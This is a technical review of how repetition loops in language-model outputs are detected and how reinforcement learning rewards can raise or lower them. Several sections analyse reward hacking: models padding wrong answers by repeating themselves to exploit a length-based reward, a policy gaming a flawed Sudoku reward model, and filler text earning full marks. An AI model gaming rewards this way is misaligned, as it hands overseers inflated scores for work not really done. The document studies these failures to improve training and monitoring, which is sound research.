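The most common measure is the share of repeated n-grams. A program lists every run of n consecutive tokens in a text, or in its most recent stretch, and computes

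$$\text{repeated share} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct n-grams}}{\text{number of n-grams}}$$

If each word counts as one token, "the cat sat" written three times in a row contains seven 3-grams. "The cat sat" occurs three times, and "cat sat the" and "sat the cat" occur twice each. Only three of the seven are distinct, so the repeated share is 4/7, or 57 percent. If the phrase keeps repeating, the number of distinct 3-grams stays at three and the share approaches 100 percent.

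A threshold of 50 percent would flag this text, but it would also flag a shop's opening hours written as seven lines, each reading "Monday open from nine in the morning until five in the afternoon" with only the day changed. Those 84 words contain 82 3-grams, of which 28 are distinct, so the repeated share is 66 percent, even though each line gives the hours for a different day. Checking a calculation also raises the repeated share. If a model writes 17 × 24 = 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 = 340 + 68 = 408, then writes the same line once more to confirm it, the share is 47 percent.

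The threshold therefore has to come from healthy text on the same kind of task. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, set it so that at most a chosen percentage of healthy responses raise an alarm. They also tuned the length of the stretch of text that the program examines, and settled on 1,024 tokens or more for all three models. With stretches that long, the score mostly reflects how repetitive the whole response has been, so the program flags a response with a repetitive style from early on.

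Counting repeats of one long n-gram avoids most of these false alarms. Pipis and colleagues require the same 30-gram to appear at least 20 times, so their criterion does not flag the opening hours, where the day changes every twelve words. However, it detects a loop only after a lot of text. In a loop of P tokens, a given 30-gram recurs every P tokens, so its twentieth occurrence ends 19P + 30 tokens after the first one began. For a looping paragraph of 200 tokens, that is 3,830 tokens. Under a limit of 4,096 tokens, the criterion would miss this loop unless it started almost immediately. It also misses loops in which some word or number changes at least once every 30 tokens.

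Compression measures repetition without a fixed n-gram length. A program compresses the last few thousand characters of a response with a tool such as gzip and divides the compressed size by the original size. A 60-character sentence repeated fifty times fills 3,000 characters but compresses to roughly 100 bytes, about 3 percent, while ordinary prose of that length usually compresses to around half its size. The program should measure only the end of the response because normal text before a loop can hide it. If the same loop follows 20,000 characters of reasoning that compress to 40 percent, the ratio for the whole response is still 35 percent. Any threshold that catches loops will also flag some tables and code, and it may miss a response that keeps rephrasing one doubt.

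### Repeats in a row and at the end

Consecutive repeats are stronger evidence of a loop than repeats scattered through a response. In *NPG-Muse*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on graph problems such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of airports. They define repetition as any string of at least 20 characters that occurs five times in a row, and penalize it in the reward. They find these strings in time proportional to the length of the response by building a suffix automaton, a compact graph that represents every substring of a text and lets a program count how often each occurs.

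Wang and colleagues' pseudocode checks how long a string is and how often it occurs, but not whether the occurrences are consecutive. As written, it would flag a response that compares five routes and introduces each length with "the total distance is", which has 21 characters. Even by the stricter definition in their text, a row of 100 hyphens under a table heading counts as repetition.

Another approach is to test only how the response ends. In *ShortOPD*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) needed such a test to repair a model after deleting a quarter of its parameters. They used on-policy distillation, in which a student model trains on its own rollouts and a teacher model supplies token probabilities as the training signal. The teacher was the original, intact model. Before the repair, 84 percent of the student's responses to 192 prompts ended in loops.

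Their detector checks a fixed number of tokens at the end of each rollout for a severe periodic loop. A text has period p if each token equals the one p places earlier, as the cat example does with p = 3 from its fourth word onward. Because the detector ignores everything before the final stretch, repeated structure in the middle of a finished answer does not trigger it, but it also misses loops that the model leaves before the end. It can mistake a song's closing refrain for a loop if the refrain is long enough.

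### Hidden states and language-model judges

A classifier that reads a model's hidden states can in principle detect a loop even when its wording keeps changing. Xie and colleagues (2025), as summarized by De Negri and colleagues, built one for reasoning models. It uses the final layer's hidden states to classify each chunk of a chain of thought, and it stops generation after two consecutive flagged chunks, or five if the chunks are short. On R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at temperature 0, it classified 89.8 to 93.5 percent of chunks correctly.

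Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how common loops are. In De Negri and colleagues' main test set, only 3.2 percent of one model's responses degenerated, so a detector that never flagged a loop would be right 96.8 percent of the time. Each model also needs its own classifier, because hidden states have no common meaning across models. The classifier may learn a property that only correlates with loops, such as position in the text.

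A language model acting as judge can take the task into account when identifying repetition. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to identify repetition in responses. Their "repeat rate", the share of wrong answers that are excessively long and repetitive, exceeded 60 percent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on long DeepSeek reasoning traces. One wrong answer contained the word "wait" 577 times and the same paragraph 180 times.

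This rate can rise between two stages of training even when the model loops less often, because its denominator is the number of wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions wrongly and loops on 20 of them, a repeat rate of 50 percent. If training reduces the wrong answers to 20 and the loops to 12, the repeat rate rises to 60 percent. As a share of all responses, the loops fall from 20 percent to 12 percent.

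De Negri and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 as judge and gave it detailed instructions about legitimate repetition. The judge had to check whether deleting every occurrence but the first would lose information needed for the task. By this test, a search that tries N = 41, then 42, then 43 is useful work, but returning to values already tried is not. Repetition that the prompt requests is also acceptable, unless the response runs far past the requested amount.

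Human reviewers confirmed between 97 and 99 percent of the judge's findings of degeneration, depending on the model. Most of the 17 verdicts they overturned concerned enumerations or searches that were still making progress, the case the instructions describe. The reviewers saw the judge's verdict and reasons before deciding, and only one person read each response, so the agreement may be somewhat inflated. A judge requires a model call for every response, so it is better suited to labelling samples than to checking every rollout.

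### Length as a confound

Loops make responses long, so a measure of looping can end up measuring length. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) had this problem in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* when they compared models before and after fine-tuning. They trained open models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek, mainly by SFT on about 118,000 examples. Given a question in Greek, the original models never reasoned entirely in Greek, while the released fine-tuned models did so about 98 percent of the time. The fine-tuned models also seemed to loop far less, by a factor of 29 on one measure.

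The researchers withdrew that claim after checking their metrics against the number of words in each chain of thought. Of the three definitions of looping they had tried, a repetition rate per token correlated with length at 0.44 to 0.85, and a rate computed in a fixed window correlated at 0.86 to 0.95 for models whose reasoning was shorter than the window. They then decided to redefine or drop any behavioural metric that had a correlation with length of at least 0.6, positive or negative, which removed three of their seven original measures.

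Dividing the amount of repetition by the length of the response does not remove the effect of length. Suppose a model writes 500 tokens of sound text and then repeats one sentence until it reaches the token limit. Repetition makes up 75 percent of the response if the limit is 2,000 tokens and about 94 percent if it is 8,000, although the model failed in the same way at the same point. Long sound texts also reuse more phrases than short ones, so a model that reasons at greater length can appear to loop more.

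Kirouane and Petrocheilos replaced the looping metrics with a comparison on individual questions. They selected questions that at least 80 percent of their models answered correctly and counted how often a model's chain of thought was at least three times as long as the median for that question. The original models reached this threshold on 98.0 percent of the easy questions, and the fine-tuned models did so on 0.2 to 12 percent. This comparison controls for difficulty, but it measures only length, so it cannot establish that the extra text is a loop. The result also depends on which models are included in the median. On one set of questions, the original Qwen model wrote a median of 1,010 words and a fine-tuned version wrote 150, so if most of the models included were fine-tuned, the original would reach the threshold almost every time.

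The rule of dropping metrics that correlate with length is stricter than necessary. Even a perfect count of loops would probably correlate with length, because real loops run until the response is truncated. Such a metric would remain usable if researchers compared responses to the same prompts under the same token limit and inspected long responses separately.

The same study suggests that repetition is not always a defect. The researchers applied a repetition penalty during decoding, which suppressed loops in both the original and the fine-tuned model. Accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points in the original, which is within the noise, but by 9.7 points in the fine-tuned model. They conclude that the original model repeats itself when it has no more content to produce, whereas the fine-tuned model's repeated passages are part of its reasoning.

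That is plausible, since a model that restates an intermediate result may need it for the next step. But the penalty may also have hurt the fine-tuned model by interfering with the word fragments needed for ordinary spelling. The model reasons in Greek, which takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English in these models. Either way, the loss of accuracy shows that a lower repetition rate is not an improvement in itself.

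### Alarms before a loop starts

A detector can sort finished responses very well and still be useless for preventing loops. De Negri and colleagues examined this difference in three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: the Swiss open model Apertus, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral. Each model answered each of 3,630 prompts ten times at temperature 0.7, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The prompts covered mathematics, code, medical reasoning and general instructions.

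The judge marked the onset of each loop, and reviewers corrected it where needed in the test data. The onset is the first token of the first cycle, before any repetition is visible. Reviewers kept the judge's onset in 74 percent of the confirmed loops for Apertus, 92 percent for Llama and 87 percent for Mistral. Before testing, the researchers fixed each detector's threshold at the lowest value that raised an alarm on no more than 5 percent of the healthy responses in a separate validation set.

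AUROC, the usual summary statistic, does not measure how early an alarm comes. It is the probability that a randomly chosen degenerate response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, and 0.5 is chance. A rule that only flagged the last token of any response reaching the token limit had an AUROC of about 0.999 for all three models, even though its alarm always came once the whole token budget was used. The rule scored this high because the study counts a response as degenerate only if it loops until the limit, and few healthy responses get that far.

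The table gives the percentage of detected loops in which the first alarm came before the loop began. Randomly placed alarms give the chance level, which is well above zero because some of them fall before the loop.

| Detector | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 25 | 34 | 17 |
| Count of one repeated n-gram | 14 | 30 | 7 |
| Share of repeated n-grams | 30 | 36 | 20 |
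| Low average entropy | 11 | 12 | 8 |
| Linear classifier on hidden states | 66 | 59 | 26 |

Rules based on text or entropy warned no more often than chance, or only slightly more. This is expected because the text does not repeat until the second cycle, and the model's confidence rises only when it starts copying. The classifier did much better for Apertus and Llama, where its median first alarm came 172 and 137 tokens before the onset of the loop, respectively. For Mistral, the median first alarm came 108 tokens after the onset. Training the classifier together with small weight matrices added inside the network made it flag far more of the text before a loop, but rarely moved the first alarm from after the onset to before it.

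The advance warning was also unreliable. On competitive programming and medical questions, which the researchers had kept out of training, the share of early alarms from the basic classifier fell to 20 percent for Llama and 12 percent for Mistral. Part of the signal may again reflect response length. In Apertus and Llama, loops typically began after a healthy response would have ended, and the classifiers flagged healthy responses more often the longer those responses ran.

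Loops are rare, so even a detector with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, like that of Duan and colleagues, would raise mostly false alarms. If 3.2 percent of responses loop and the detector catches all of them, only about 40 percent of its alarms are correct. De Negri and colleagues tested no interventions and did not follow a model through reinforcement learning.

### What to log during training

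A training team mostly needs to know whether loops are becoming more common, and simple detectors are good enough for that if their settings stay fixed throughout the run. The repetition rate should be the share of all rollouts that are flagged as repetitive, measured each time on the same prompts with the same temperature and token limit. If the reward includes a repetition penalty, the team needs a different detector for monitoring, because the policy may learn to avoid only the patterns that the penalty covers.

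The truncation rate should be reported on its own and split by whether the response was looping. ShortOPD tracks both the share of rollouts that end in a loop and the share that reach the limit without one. Looping needs to be reduced, but truncation without a loop may mean only that the limit is too low. When preparing a reinforcement learning run, Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that about 90 percent of completions hit a limit of 1,024 tokens. They raised it to 1,536 because truncated completions received no reward for correctness, so the policy was learning little except to finish and to follow the format.

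Averaging length and entropy over a batch can hide the difference between a few extreme loops and a general change in the policy. Suppose 95 rollouts have 500 tokens each and five loop for 8,000 tokens each. The five loops contain 46 percent of all tokens, so if their entropy is near zero, they nearly halve the average entropy per token even though the other 95 responses have not changed. Computing entropy for each response and plotting length distributions separately for correct and wrong answers can distinguish the two cases.

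The training loss cannot replace these measurements. Early in one run by Zhang and colleagues, 55 to 75 percent of rollouts ended in loops while the distillation loss was at its lowest. Once a loop started, the teacher also predicted the next repeat, so its predictions barely differed from the student's. The average divergence between the two was 0.0014 on repeated tokens and 0.051 on ordinary ones.

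Before their reinforcement learning run, Kirouane and Petrocheilos chose signals that would stop training, including a collapse in entropy, a response length more than double its starting level, and a reward that rose while more answers lacked the final line the prompt requested. None of these occurred. They trained one of the fine-tuned Qwen models using GRPO, with rewards for correctness, format and finishing in time, and cut the share of answers without that line from 24.1 to 2.5 percent. An otherwise identical run with random rewards left it at 22.1 percent. In another run, they also rewarded the model for following explicit instructions about which language to reason in. When told to reason in English about a Greek question, the model did so 53.9 percent of the time, up from 44.8 percent. Each figure comes from a single run.

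The researchers also stored every rollout with its prompt and the separate parts of its reward, so they could trace any unusual number back to the text that produced it. Reading these texts matters because some degeneration contains no repetition. When the researchers tested a draft of their reward before training, fluent Greek text with no calculations could earn full marks. A team is most likely to notice such filler by regularly reading a random sample of rollouts, along with the longest and the highest-scoring ones.

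## Whether reinforcement learning raises or lowers the rate of repetition

To find out whether reinforcement learning causes repetition, researchers need to test the same model before and after training, on the same prompts and with the same token limit. They also need a control, such as an otherwise identical run with random rewards, because any further training can change how long a model writes. Few published runs include even the before-and-after test. Among those that do, one model repeated itself in most of its responses after reinforcement learning, another hardly changed, and several repeated themselves much less.

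Reinforcement learning can raise or lower the rate of repetition, depending on which rollouts are rewarded. Suppose a model produces four rollouts for a mathematics problem. Rollout A gives the right answer and stops. B gives the right answer but repeats it until it is truncated. C gives a wrong answer and stops, and D loops without reaching an answer. If the checker accepts B's answer, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and the GRPO advantages are 1, 1, −1, −1. The update makes B's repeated answers more probable and D's loop less probable. If every truncated rollout scores zero, only A earns a reward. B and D both get an advantage of −0.58, so the update discourages both loops.

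### A mathematics run that ended in repeated answers

*ROSS* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest rate of repetition after reinforcement learning. The paper presents a way to retrain a model on its own earlier rollouts. The researchers had trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Afterwards, the model often solved a problem and then kept writing final answers. In one response, it wrote 106 repeatedly until it ran out of tokens.

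To measure this, they counted the formatted boxes in which models usually put the final answer to a mathematics problem. They classed a response as repetitive if it contained at least five boxes. On three sets of competition problems, 84.5 percent of the responses were repetitive, with an average of 628 boxes per response. The count is only a proxy for repetition because the boxed answers need not be identical, but an ordinary solution needs just one box.

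The researchers give no repetition rate for Qwen3.5-4B before reinforcement learning, so their result shows that a model can repeat itself heavily after this training, but not that the training increased the repetition.

They then tried to remove the behaviour. From the first 48 steps of the run, they took rollouts with correct final answers and had another language model, GLM-5.2, mark the passages worth imitating. They kept 25,869 rollouts for supervised fine-tuning. They gave the model each full rollout but trained it to reproduce only the marked passages. They fine-tuned both the model that had gone through reinforcement learning and the original Qwen3.5-4B this way.

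| Measure (limit of 16,384 tokens) | After reinforcement learning | Retrained from that model | Retrained from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive responses (%) | 84.5 | 21.5 | 24.5 |
| Boxed answers per response | 628.3 | 63.0 | 91.6 |
| Average length (tokens) | 13,895 | 9,778 | 9,606 |
| Responses reaching the limit (%) | 68–74 | about 15 | 15–17 |
| Accuracy (%) | 52.05 | 63.65 | 65.59 |

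Retraining cut the repetition rate by three quarters and raised accuracy. Doubling the token limit without retraining the model left accuracy practically unchanged at 51.62 percent, and the model continued to repeat boxed answers after correct solutions.

The model in the last column of the table never went through reinforcement learning itself, yet about a quarter of its responses were repetitive. Either the original model already tended to repeat its answers, or the tendency came from training on the rollouts. Telling these apart would require the missing baseline, a measurement of the original model. The paper also reports no ordinary SFT on whole rollouts for the 4-billion-parameter model, so the reduction may come more from SFT in general than from the choice of passages.

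### A clinical model that hardly changed

In *MamaReason*, Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026) tested a medical model before and after reinforcement learning. They adapted Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, to diagnose problems in mothers and children. They first fine-tuned it on 10,122 examples of clinical reasoning, then trained it by reinforcement learning on 1,000 invented cases. They tested both versions on the same 434 case descriptions, using greedy decoding and allowing up to 3,000 tokens for the reasoning and a diagnosis in a set format.

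Out of 434 cases, the SFT model failed to give an acceptable answer in 93 (21.4 percent), and the model after reinforcement learning failed in 94 (21.7 percent). Almost all of these responses were still in the reasoning part when they reached the length limit. The few shorter ones ended in an exact cycle, a block of 8 to 32 tokens repeated at least three times. The problem therefore existed before reinforcement learning, which neither fixed it nor made it noticeably worse. However, a sample of this size could miss a real change of a few percentage points in either direction.

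Adewuyi and colleagues also looked for repetition in the failed responses, since an answer can be unfinished without being a loop. They searched the last 500 reasoning tokens for statements of a chosen diagnosis, such as "Let's go with gastroschisis". Their rules could extract a diagnosis from 75 failed responses of each model. The same diagnosis was chosen at least twice in 26 of the SFT model's responses and in 35 of those from the model after reinforcement learning. This is weak evidence of an increase, because a difference of this size between two groups of 75 could easily arise by chance. The researchers had also developed the rules on the later model's responses, so the rules may have missed some of the SFT model's phrasing.

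The share of repeated four-word sequences follows a similar pattern. The median was between 43 and 47 percent in the SFT model's failed responses and about 50 percent in the later model's, compared with about 5 percent in both models' successful responses. Length accounts for some of the gap between failed and successful responses.

The comparison is fair in that both models were tested on the same cases under the same limit, but the reinforcement learning was light. It used only four rollouts for each of the 1,000 cases, or 4,000 in total. A frozen copy of the SFT model generated all of them, so they could not contain any behaviour the policy developed during training. This design could hardly have produced a self-reinforcing rise in repetition. The result resembles that of the Phi-4 comparison by Pipis and colleagues, in which a light round of reinforcement learning also left the looping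 rate nearly unchanged.

### Large falls in truncation

The largest decreases come from a study that measured truncation. *Expanding Reasoning Potential in Foundation Model by Learning Diverse Chains of Thought* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines which data best prepare a model for reinforcement learning. It compares three versions of a model with 85 billion parameters, 6 billion of which are used for each token. The versions differ in their mid-training, a stage between pretraining and SFT. One was trained only on general educational text. The other two were also trained on long reasoning traces, one using a large pool and the other using a selection from that pool with especially useful patterns of reasoning.

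All three then went through the same SFT on 60,000 reasoning traces and the same 300 steps of reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of truncated responses on four mathematics tests, before and after reinforcement learning.

| Mid-training data | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | HMMT 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text only | 82.3 → 44.7 | 85.7 → 45.1 | 85.1 → 48.8 | 80.8 → 45.7 |
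| Pool of reasoning traces | 70.9 → 2.2 | 73.2 → 2.9 | 82.2 → 1.6 | 82.7 → 0.9 |
| Selected reasoning traces | 61.6 → 5.8 | 57.1 → 5.2 | 71.5 → 4.6 | 75.3 → 3.8 |

A response that loops to the length limit is always truncated, so such looping must have become rare in the two versions that had seen reasoning traces, at most 6 percent on any test. How much looping fell is unknown, because some of the responses truncated before reinforcement learning may have been sound but too long. The longer limit in reinforcement learning may also have contributed to the fall. SFT used sequences of up to 16,384 tokens, while reinforcement learning allowed 32,768, which gave the models practice in finishing longer answers.

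Truncation can also fall without any improvement in reasoning. The version trained only on general text finished about half of its responses after reinforcement learning, up from fewer than one in five. But its accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed at 0.3 percent, and its average over five mathematics tests fell from 10.5 to 9.4 percent.

### Loop rates at each stage of training

Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* is the only source here that reports the rate of loops directly at several stages of training. It describes a 1.2-billion-parameter model designed to reason on phones and laptops. On a set of representative prompts, 15.74 percent of responses ended in "doom loops" after mid-training and 14.98 percent after SFT. The rate fell to 4.32 percent after preference training and to 0.36 percent after RLVR.

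Most of the fall, 10.7 of the 15 percentage points, came before RLVR, during direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses without generating new rollouts. To build the pairs, Liquid AI sampled six responses to each prompt from the SFT model, and a judge model chose the best one as the preferred response. If any of the six looped, the company used a looping response as the rejected one, regardless of the judge's score, so DPO trained directly against loops.

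RLVR then removed more than nine tenths of the remaining loops, but Liquid AI added a penalty for repeated n-grams early in this stage, so the penalty's effect can't be separated from that of rewarding correct answers in these figures. The figures do show that training that includes reinforcement learning can end with very few loops when developers target them.

Liquid AI reports that preference training on pairs of responses cut the loop rate of an early version of a larger model, LFM2.5-2.6B, from 10.2 to 1.4 percent. But longer training tended to degrade the model and often created new loops.

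### Repeated actions in a research agent

In models that operate software, a loop can consist of the same search repeated many times. Qu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LiteResearcher*, trained a 4-billion-parameter agent that answers questions by searching the web and reading pages. Some of the protection against loops came before reinforcement learning, when they discarded SFT examples in which the agent made the same tool call more than three times.

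During reinforcement learning, the agent earned a reward only if it placed its answer between designated tags and a judge model accepted that answer. An agent that kept searching until it ran out of room to answer should therefore have earned nothing. Accuracy on GAIA, a test for general assistants, rose from 55.6 percent after supervised fine-tuning to 71.3 percent after reinforcement learning. As training went on, the agent also visited more pages and wrote more blocks of reasoning per trajectory (its full sequence of reasoning and actions).

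Accuracy rose along with the number of actions, which suggests that the extra actions were useful, but the totals do not separate repeated actions from new ones. In one trajectory, the agent took 140 steps to identify an author from six biographical clues. It rejected more than 20 candidates, then searched for the rarest clue, a childhood nightmare about a wolf, and found the right person. A detector that counted broadly similar searches as repeats might have stopped the agent before it found the author.

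### When repetition costs reward

Reinforcement learning may reduce the kinds of repetition that lower the reward and leave other kinds unchanged or increase them, which would explain much of the disagreement. This is an inference from the studies' designs, because none of them changed only how the reward treats loops, but it fits the details of several runs.

In the *ROSS* run, repeating a correct answer seems not to have lowered the model's score, at least in evaluation. At least 68 percent of its responses reached the token limit, so at most 32 percent ended on their own, yet 52 percent of the answers were correct. At least about a fifth of all responses must therefore have been truncated and still marked correct. If the checker used in training also accepted truncated responses, rollouts like B in the earlier example received full marks, and each update made their endings more probable.

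The reward in *MamaReason* could also give credit for content that appeared only in the reasoning. Two of its four parts, which covered clinical findings and management, searched the whole response for matching words, including the reasoning. The other two, which covered the diagnosis and its urgency, used the reasoning if they found nothing in the visible answer. A rollout could therefore earn a high reward without finishing. Adewuyi and colleagues point out that repeating content that already matches can leave the score unchanged, and suggest testing a reward for closing the answer.

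The Greek model of Kirouane and Petrocheilos is the opposite case and the closest to a controlled test. They rewarded the model partly for finishing in time, and this training nearly eliminated answers without the required final line. Random rewards made little difference, so the content of the reward caused nearly all of the improvement. However, an answer can lack the final line for reasons other than a loop.

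This explanation is incomplete, because a reward that doesn't depend on repetition gives no reason for repetition to increase. Rollouts that are otherwise equally good would get the same advantage whether or not they repeat answers. An increase needs another cause, such as a chance association between repetition and correct answers in the early rollouts, or a way of averaging the loss that favours long responses. *ROSS* doesn't establish which of these, if any, affected its model.

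### The starting model

*Expanding Reasoning Potential* provides the best evidence that the starting model matters, because it compares three versions of a model that went through identical SFT and reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the version that had seen only general text still had nearly half of its responses truncated, while the others rarely did. A plausible reason is that this version almost never solved a problem on the hardest tests. A group of rollouts that all fail provides no learning signal, so reinforcement learning does little to teach such a model to finish with a correct answer.

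The truncation rate before reinforcement learning is a poor predictor of the rate afterwards. Before reinforcement learning, the version trained on the whole pool of traces had a higher truncation rate on all four tests than the version trained on selected traces, but afterwards it had a lower rate.

Model size may also matter. *ROSS* trained both the 4-billion-parameter model and a larger one, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on the same mathematics problems with a similar recipe. GLM-5.2 then examined 600 correct rollouts from the larger model's run in which the reviewing model had excluded some text from imitation. It sorted the excluded text by its main fault and found mistakes and detours, but assigned no rollouts to the category for repetition and reward hacking. This suggests that the recipe alone did not cause the smaller model's repetition. But the sample covers only training rollouts with correct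 answers, and the two models differ in architecture as well as size.

### Limits in training and evaluation

A reward can affect only the text that a model writes before the training limit. *MamaReason* stopped training rollouts at 2,048 tokens but allowed 3,000 in the evaluation. The larger *ROSS* model trained with a limit of 10,240 tokens, and if the smaller one did too, its evaluation at 16,384 tokens also went well beyond its training limit. No reward applied to the last third or so of these evaluation responses. A loop that started shortly before the training limit would have looked minor in training but filled thousands of tokens in the evaluation.

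This may have made the results of both studies look worse, but the limit cannot fully explain them. In *MamaReason*, only 8 of the 102 responses that had no answer after 2,000 tokens produced one in the next 1,000. Many of these responses had probably become stuck within the range that training covered.

### How the definition changes the result

Two common definitions of repetition give different rates even within one run. In *ROSS*, 84.5 percent of responses had at least five boxed answers, but at most 74 percent reached the token limit, so more than a tenth of all responses repeated the answer and then stopped before the limit. A measure based on truncation, such as the one in *Expanding Reasoning Potential*, would count those responses as healthy.

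What counts as a repeat can matter even more. After reinforcement learning, 95 percent of the failed *MamaReason* responses with an extractable diagnosis mentioned that diagnosis at least twice near the end of the reasoning. So did 99 percent of the successful responses, because doctors also name the likely disease more than once when they reason through a case. Counting mentions would therefore have shown no sign of looping. When Adewuyi and colleagues counted only statements that settled on a diagnosis, the figures were 47 percent for the failed responses and 4 percent for the successful ones.

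## How rewards come to favour repetitive text

Reinforcement learning makes repetition more common when its updates favour repetitive responses. Developers rarely intend this. The bias comes from rewards meant to encourage something else, from the way an algorithm averages its loss, or from a reward model or teacher that scores repetitive text too highly.

### Rewards for the final answer alone

The simplest reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. If the checker finds the correct answer in the right place, the response gets 1 whether it contains two lines of working or the same two lines repeated four hundred times. The token limit discourages repetition somewhat, because a response that is cut off before it reaches an answer gets 0. This effect is much weaker if the checker accepts answers from truncated responses, as may have happened in the *ROSS* run.

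Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, used this reward to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PPO, after fine-tuning both on long reasoning traces from QwQ-32B-Preview. Both models' responses grew until many exceeded the limit, and accuracy fell, at some points to near zero. The share of overlong responses levelled off below 100 percent, which the researchers take as a sign that the limit had begun to act as a length penalty. They don't report how much of the extra text was repetitive, so the experiment shows only that this reward does little to control length.

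### Rewards for length

Yeo and colleagues then put length into the reward. They wanted correct answers to score above wrong ones and short correct answers above long correct ones. Among wrong answers, they wanted the long ones to score higher, so that the model would think for longer about problems it was likely to get wrong. Their Cosine Reward for a response of L tokens, with a limit of L_max, is

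$$R(L) = r_{end} + \tfrac{1}{2}(r_0 - r_{end})\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{max}}\right)$$

Here r₀ is the reward at length zero and r_end is the reward just short of the limit. For correct answers the reward falls from 2 to 1 as the response gets longer, and for wrong answers it rises from −10 to 0. A response that reaches the limit gets −10.

| Share of the limit used | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
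|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 50% | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 75% | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| 100% | −10 | −10 |

A model that cannot solve a problem can still gain 7.1 points by lengthening its wrong answer from a quarter of the length limit to three quarters. Solving the problem at the original length would gain 10.4 points.

Padding can raise the expected reward even when the model is probably right. Suppose an answer is correct with probability p, and the model adds text that doesn't change the answer. The rewards for correct and wrong answers follow the same curve, but the reward for wrong answers covers a range of 10 points and the reward for correct answers a range of 1. Padding that lowers the reward for a correct answer by x points therefore raises the reward for a wrong answer by 10x. The expected change in reward is 10x(1 − p) − xp, which is positive whenever p is below 10/11, or about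 91 percent, as long as the response stays under the length limit.

The Cosine Reward initially stabilized the Llama model's response length and training accuracy, as intended, and improved its benchmark results. With enough training, however, the model started to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. It also used "alternatively" less often, a word Yeo and colleagues counted as a sign that the model was trying another approach. The pressure toward longer responses was strongest when training accuracy was low, as the calculation above predicts.

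The researchers give no repetition rate, and counting one word is a rough way to measure changes of approach. A second run, which penalised repeated n-grams, gives better evidence that the extra text was padding, because its responses were shorter and its benchmark results better. But the same penalty did not stop responses from growing explosively in another run, where the reward for correct answers rose with length, up to 10 points, and wrong answers received nothing.

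### Dividing the loss by length

Long responses can have an advantage even if the reward ignores length. The common form of GRPO, which Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026) set out in *Demystifying OPD*, averages the loss over the tokens of each rollout before it averages over rollouts. Leaving aside clipping and the division by the group size, each token's weight in the update is

$$w_i = \frac{A_i}{L_i}$$

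where A_i is the advantage of rollout i and L_i is its number of tokens. Two rollouts with the same advantage therefore have the same total weight, but each token of the longer one counts for less.

Suppose two wrong answers to one prompt each have an advantage of −0.58, but one has 100 tokens and the other loops for 10,000. Dividing the advantage by the answer's length gives each token a weight of −0.0058 in the short answer and −0.000058 in the long one. If the answers are identical until the last token of the short one, where it stops and the long one starts over, the update penalises stopping a hundred times as heavily as starting over. The model therefore becomes more likely to keep writing, even though both answers were wrong.

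The loop still gets a total penalty of 0.58, but most of it is spread over the repeated tokens, and the choice that started the loop gets almost none. The penalty on the repeats has little effect once the model gives each one a probability close to 1. When a token has probability p, its log-probability changes with its logit at a rate of 1 − p, which is only 0.001 if p is 0.999.

Dividing by length favours long answers when they are wrong but short answers when they are correct. With an advantage of 1.73, each token of a correct 100-token answer gets 0.0173, while each token of a correct 10,000-token answer gets 0.000173. Whether responses get longer overall depends partly on how often the model is wrong, so hard problems are again the most likely source of padding.

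According to Luo and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO, which removes the divisions by response length and by the standard deviation of the rewards. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, each wrong answer then has an advantage of −0.25, which applies to every token regardless of response length. The choices to stop and to start over now get equal penalties. DAPO, another training recipe from 2025, also reweights the loss to counter the bias toward length.

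As a side effect, the correction gives a response of 10,000 tokens a hundred times the total weight of a response of 100 tokens. This is useful when the long response is a loop with a negative advantage. But if the checker gives full marks to a response that repeats its correct answer until truncation, Dr. GRPO would reinforce all those repeats at full weight, whereas dividing by length would have diluted them. The correction therefore works best with a reward that gives such a response no credit.

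It is harder to establish how much looping the division by length causes in practice. Luo and colleagues compared models on six mathematics tests. Oat-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO, averaged 43.8 percent, while their own model, trained with GRPO from the same base model, averaged 45.5 percent. However, they trained their model on their own data and the comparison doesn't measure repetition, so it is not a test of Dr. GRPO's correction.

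### Reward models and unfamiliar text

A reward model that is accurate on its test data can still mislead a policy, because the policy's text changes during training and may stop resembling that data. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) showed this with small models in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*. Their main test case was Sudoku, with each 9 × 9 grid written as a sequence of 81 numbers. A generator received the first 36 to 80 numbers and had to complete the grid without breaking the rules. The reward was a classifier's estimated probability that the finished grid was valid.

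In one experiment, the researchers trained the classifier on a million grids, half of them labelled valid. The half labelled valid included 500 planted invalid grids that all ended in 7, and no other grid in the data ended in 7. The classifier correctly classified 99.3 percent of the test grids, but it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers tried. During reinforcement learning, the share of the generator's grids that ended in 7 rose to around 85 percent. The average reward climbed above 0.8, yet fewer than 15 percent of the grids were valid. A generator trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the planted ones, produced a valid grid 74.7 percent of the time.

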